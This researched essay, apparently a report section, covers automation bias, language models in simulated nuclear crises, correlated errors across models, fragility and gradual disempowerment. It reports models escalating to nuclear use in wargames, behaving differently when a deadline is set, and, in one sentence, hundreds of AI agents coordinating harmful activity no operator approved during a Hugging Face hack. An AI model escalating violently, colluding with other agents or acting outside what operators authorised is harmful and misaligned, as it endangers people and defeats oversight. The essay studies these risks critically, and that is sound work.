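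People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, these figures include people who correctly changed a wrong answer, so they measure reliance on AI better than they measure automation bias.

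Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than to whether it was a person or a machine.

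This suggests that training can help, though the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets volunteered for a survey that offered course credit, and the public had taken theirs three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is doubtful because it seems to cover nearly all the cadets' easy rounds with AI advice, even ones in which they had no reason to change an answer that was already right. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and they count 516 trials.

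The experiment was also much easier than working at a real air-defence post. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado could not look at the aircraft and believed a missile was coming straight at them. Survey participants risked nothing by waiting or getting the answer wrong.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also studied what AI models would do in the role of the leaders. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, control simulated nations. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated significantly at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now far out of date.

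The most widely reported experiment is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which they did not have to follow, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a player's choice with a more extreme action, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

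At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once by choice. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent step back only about a quarter of the time.

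GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game to the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated how readily it used nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, produced less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to scenarios written by international relations experts. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent.

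The two results differ less than they appear to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. An adviser that seems safe in a single answer may therefore be dangerous over a long crisis. The remaining difference probably comes from the models and the design of the games.

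Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times and found that a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency resembles the noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein found among judges. An adviser who consulted the model only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite recommendation.

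The language a model uses can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to advise a country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the country was already certain to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to write all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but reasoning in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, nearly always recommended a strike, regardless of language. The game rewarded launching and never mentioned civilians, so the rates are a poor guide to real crises, but they do show that a minor instruction can greatly change a model's advice.

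### What simulated games can predict

Payne's games cannot fairly represent how human leaders behave. Suppose there have been 20 crises since 1945 in which a nuclear attack was a serious possibility. If each had carried a 95 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of all 20 passing without it would be practically zero. But by the rule of three, 20 crises without nuclear use are still compatible with a risk of up to about 15 per cent in each. Payne similarly suggests that the taboo on nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because leaders have never faced enough pressure to break it.

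It is harder to say whether the games predict what AI models would recommend in a real crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a small wargame at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players could write their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis in two versions but used nuclear weapons in the third, in which the researchers told one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals game designers set cause much of the escalation in such studies, but they ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design.

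Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. Models learn more from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and deterrence, than from officials’ discussions of restraint, which often happen in private. Both explanations could be true. An earlier experiment by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), counts against the idea that models always escalate, because the models chose the most extreme option only once in more than 700 decisions.

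Framing also seems to affect newer models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both since replaced by stronger models), in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt emphasised coercion, while prompts that emphasised norms greatly reduced escalation. The study counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, as well as military moves, so it does not show that newer models are more likely to use nuclear weapons.

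The comparison with people is the weakest part of this research. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a US-China conflict. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their results.

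Keay reports that his simulations agreed with human exercises. In both, nuclear use tended to be limited and occurred when a side was about to lose a regional war, not when the state was close to collapse. But he had included lessons from human wargames in the model's instructions, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

A more useful experiment would randomly assign experienced officers to play the same crisis with or without an AI adviser, and make the adviser wrong in some games. League and Dawson want researchers to study such human-AI teams because leaders are more likely to consult a model than to hand over the decision. The results would still come from a game, but they would show whether people catch the adviser's mistakes or follow it into a war they would otherwise have avoided.

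### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. Such promises are easy to make but hard to verify, since no state lets a rival inspect the software in its command centres.

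Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launches cover only the final decision. A leader who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported an attack is still formally in control. A stronger commitment would guarantee the leader time to decide and at least one source of warning that does not pass through the same software. Waiting could allow an enemy to destroy a country's missiles before they are launched, but this is less of a concern for countries with missiles on submarines, which would probably survive a first strike.

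Governments have promised less about conventional weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It urges states to train people who use military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias, but it is not binding.

AI is reducing the time and staff needed to choose targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of an American unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite reports that US forces used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, cutting some steps from hours or days to minutes. Officers still approve the strikes, but with a hundredth of the staff, each may have much less time to question a target.

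On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

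Much will depend on how the negotiators define human control. A rule that only required a person to approve each attack would have allowed the Patriot crew to fire at the Tornado. To prevent that kind of accident, the rules would also have to require that the person have enough time and independent information to discover that the machine is wrong.

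## Many sectors relying on the same AI models

The language models that researchers tested in simulated nuclear crises also screen job applicants, summarise patients' notes and write software. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested. If employers, banks and hospitals all consult the same few models, one flaw could affect many otherwise unrelated decisions. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop and can lose it to a single disease.

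### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing comparable to a crop disease strikes. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, either by its own judgement or with an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

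Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. Each firm, using its own judgement, ranks the outstanding candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 20 per cent, and the two firms err independently. The algorithm is more accurate and ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent.

| How the firms rank | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them hires her |
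|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 47.5% with it, 38% without it | 85.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Suppose two firms are hiring from the same pool of candidates, and both can use the same algorithm to rank them. Each firm can improve its chances of a good hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet when both use it, each can do worse than if the algorithm had never existed. If the shared ranking puts a candidate last, both firms pass her over, whereas a separate judgement by one of the firms would give her another chance.

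The loss is often small and would be hard to notice. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, total value falls by about 4 per cent. Under one standard statistical model of ranking errors there is no loss, and an algorithm that is accurate enough leaves everyone better off. So the theorem shows that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions without any shock, but it does not show that the drop is likely to be large.

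Raghavan has since defended monoculture against its critics, many of whom fear that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm will be locked out of every job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that firms with vacancies move down the list, so the same number of people end up without work. They accept that a variety of algorithms brings in more information. A vendor could keep that advantage by combining many algorithms into one, though they are unsure whether this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

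Their reply is weaker when several sectors share a model. Suppose an employer, a lender and a landlord each wrongly reject 10 per cent of people. If their errors are independent, all three wrongly reject one person in 1,000. If they share a model that wrongly rejects the same people each time, all three wrongly reject one person in ten. Each sector's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who checked the sectors separately would see no difference. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues documented that separately deployed models can give the same individuals the same result. It is less clear how often this happens across decisions as different as hiring and lending.

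### Shared mistakes among language models

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

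When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models and 42 per cent of the time on the other leaderboard. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 and 13 per cent of the time. Random picking is a low standard, because question writers include wrong answers that look right, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other.

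Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs for a simulated job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used models chosen at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm were presumably unsuitable. When each firm had one post to fill, the firms together made the worst hires if they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires with the newest models from different companies. These models resembled each other more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lack of variety.

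Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, reach a similar conclusion about using one model to check another. They tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

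If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false statement at a rate of p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]. With error rates of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of false statements. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, while cutting both error rates to 15 per cent instead lowers it to 6.8 per cent. A hospital choosing a second model to check the first should therefore care about its accuracy at least as much as about who made it.

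Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. Chen's estimate, calculated from how often pairs of models failed together, was about 2.3 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a wrong answer key would look like a failure by every model.

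Some combinations of models are less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the groups that differed most by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, while the errors of a group of other models correlated at 0.90. A buyer can therefore find models that fail differently, but has to test them on the work they will do.

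Tieman and Markou also cite a real case, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused to take part. One might expect more objections from a group of several hundred people.

### Do people trained alike err together?

Members of a profession can make the same mistake for decades. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium usually caused them. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so the fair comparison for a shared AI model is a profession whose members share the same training.

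Nobody seems to have run Kim and colleagues' test on such a profession. The closest evidence comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models, all now old, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research that Spiro cites.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Unless the earlier researchers used equally surprising events, the two figures do not measure the same thing.

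Spiro also found that before ChatGPT appeared, people tended to misjudge the same subjects as the models later did, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing, although the analysis covered only five subject areas. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters had since moved towards the models' answers, but the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

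Professionals who share a belief still apply it unevenly. The federal judges in the 1981 study had similar training but gave very different sentences for the same case. Such inconsistency does harm, but it also keeps a mistaken belief from affecting every case in the same way. Decision-makers who all rely on the same model lose this accidental protection.

People also vary their choices more readily than language models do when there is a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models' choices were much more alike than people's when neither had an incentive to agree. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment in which models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, whereas people varied theirs. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the AI agents began with an extreme consensus about which carriers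 to use. Whether the consensus lasted depended on how the market was organised, because prices, capacity and ratings all responded to the agents' choices.

People can also mistake similar wording for similar thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programming contests, found that AI assistants made people's code look more alike, but people still took varied approaches to the problem. It adds that their approaches might become more alike too if users came to believe that the AI knew better.

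### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* extends the concern from shared models to technology in general. Nick Bostrom had described the risk that a technology could destroy the civilisation that invents it. Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse even without such a technology, because useful technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility grows until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

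Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. One is that new technology keeps favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as farming, communications or transport. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Companies have cited AI as a reason to employ fewer people, which removes spare capacity, but CrowdStrike and others have adopted slower, safer updates after a failure. The assumption is hard to disprove because one fragile system is enough to satisfy it.

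Another assumption is that economic growth never leaves enough spare resources to make robustness affordable. AI could prove this wrong by making many things abundant. The Carnegie proposals to build resilience into AI projects now, while investment is high, also depend, more modestly, on having resources to spare. Manheim doubts that abundance would be enough, because competition may use up the surplus.

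The hypothesis also assumes that fragility stays hard to detect. AI has begun to weaken this assumption for programming errors, as the surge in software patches in November 2026 showed. But the worst outages that month involved unexpected connections, which a tool that finds programming errors may miss. One such connection was between a new router in Arkansas and air traffic control across the country.

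Growing fragility would lead to collapse only if societies also lost the simpler alternatives, failures were rare enough for systems to become too complex to repair or replace in time, and failures spread or shared a cause. The last condition can hold without anyone noticing. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

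Manheim's strongest argument is that companies spend less on preventing failure than would be best for society, because a company that fails can lose only what it owns, while its customers and their customers lose more. Moderate spending may even make things worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have revealed a problem while systems were still simple.

The hypothesis gives no timescale, which is its weakness. Even if the risk of collapse stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a collapse within 1,000 years is 63 per cent, so collapse can be nearly certain in the very long run without society becoming more fragile. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to show that the yearly risk is rising, but disasters of this size are too rare to show a trend. They could instead measure whether critical industries are losing alternative suppliers and the ability to work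 without their main systems.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger from systems that keep working but no longer serve people, whereas Manheim is concerned with systems that stop working. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and pass on ideas. These needs give people influence even when nobody grants it willingly. If AI can do the work, people may gradually lose that influence, even if machines never rebel and no single decision hands over power.

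*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the claim as one about incentives that could lead the economy, culture and the state each to stop following human preferences. For example, a government that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would have less reason to keep voters educated and content. Some oil-rich states already fund themselves without taxing most citizens and give them little say. Norway shows that this is not inevitable, although it was a democracy long before it found oil.

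Competition could speed up the process, since a company that requires human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an earlier warning by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell about "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems", as companies automate to act faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that people who delegate a decision keep power over it as long as they can overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. California used such power when it ordered Waymo off its freeways. Australians had courts and elections throughout Robodebt, but it still took four years to stop, so having such powers is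 weak evidence that institutions will use them in time.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a town has lost some control over its water if its water company can no longer run the pumps by hand, regardless of who makes the everyday decisions.

The American unemployment rate was 4.4 per cent in February 2026, so the economy as a whole still depended on human work (Rohde, 2026). In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde warns that such figures can hide a loss of skill. AI produces work that looks finished, so managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind the work and hire fewer beginners. The loss becomes apparent only years later, when something unusual breaks and too few people understand it.

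This is Bainbridge's argument about the next generation of operators, applied to offices. Rohde offers no new data but cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them faster. The slowdown is probably out of date because AI models have improved so much since then, but the finding that skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own work is still useful.

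### Time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with much of this. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan said he expected AI's transformative effects to take decades. An invention can spread only as fast as organisations learn to use it, so institutions should have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would do more harm than good, and they want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the case for resilience to more diffuse harms, because institutions cannot predict most of them and will have to react quickly.

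The speed of adoption counts against part of their argument. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and more than half the population uses it in some countries. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share is probably still below 10 per cent. But people who ask a chatbot for advice still make the decision themselves, and few uses of AI in British finance were fully autonomous in late 2024. AI use can therefore spread quickly even if AI is slow to replace human decisions. Monoculture may develop before that replacement happens, because a thousand managers who all ask the same model for advice can make the same mistake even though each formally decides alone.

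Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures are voluntary. They also describe a dilemma for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Resilience is attractive partly because it avoids much of this dilemma. A hospital that can work without its software is better prepared whether the threat turns out to be a bad update, a cyberattack or a flawed model.

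AI can increase resilience as well as reduce it. It can find security flaws, and it can free staff to serve as backup. Software cut radiologists' workload in the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example. With a similar reduction, a health service could employ fewer radiologists, or it could keep some of those it no longer needs every day and give them regular practice so that they can cover an outage. The software would be equally accurate either way, but the service could cope without it only if it had kept the extra radiologists.

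Manheim and Narayanan both recommend investing in resilience, but companies are likely to invest too little because, as Manheim points out, they pay the cost while everyone shares the benefit. The adaptation argument therefore works only if governments require or pay for spare capacity. Narayanan's advice to policymakers was "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", but these two aims can conflict if diffusion mainly means that more organisations adopt the same few models.

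### What can be measured now

Counting brands is a poor way to measure how concentrated the supply of AI models is. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the companies, so a customer could have bought both models as a precaution and probably gained almost nothing from the second. Different developers can also depend on the same intermediary. Chen's study reached all 67 of its models through OpenRouter, an online marketplace, and anyone who relied on it alone could lose access to models from 21 developers at once.

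No public register appears to list which models hospitals, banks, courts and utilities use, or for which decisions. Without one, nobody can say how many essential services a single faulty model would affect. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied what happens when several firms use the same one.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. An auditor asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, both must have accepted the false one. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

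Researchers have rarely used interruptions to AI services as natural experiments to study how much people depend on them. One such study used the interruption in Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks from the end of March 2023 after the data-protection authority intervened. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. They probably spent some of the lost time getting around the block, since use of tools for bypassing it rose.

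That is reassuring about a short interruption in 2023, when few people had used such tools for long and many could still reach them. It may not hold for an outage with no workaround, or for workers who have never done the job without AI. Using a second provider may not help if both depend on the same supplier. In November 2025, for example, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

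There is even less evidence on fallbacks. As in finance, switching to another model helps less when the first one is wrong than when it is offline. Chen tested programs that tried to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The most accurate program was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

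Drills in which an organisation turns off its main model would help, but if only one organisation runs them at a time, they can make its backup seem more reliable than it is. In a real outage, thousands of customers might switch to the same rival within minutes, and it might not have enough computing capacity for them all. Regulators and providers would have to work together to test whether backup providers could handle such a surge.
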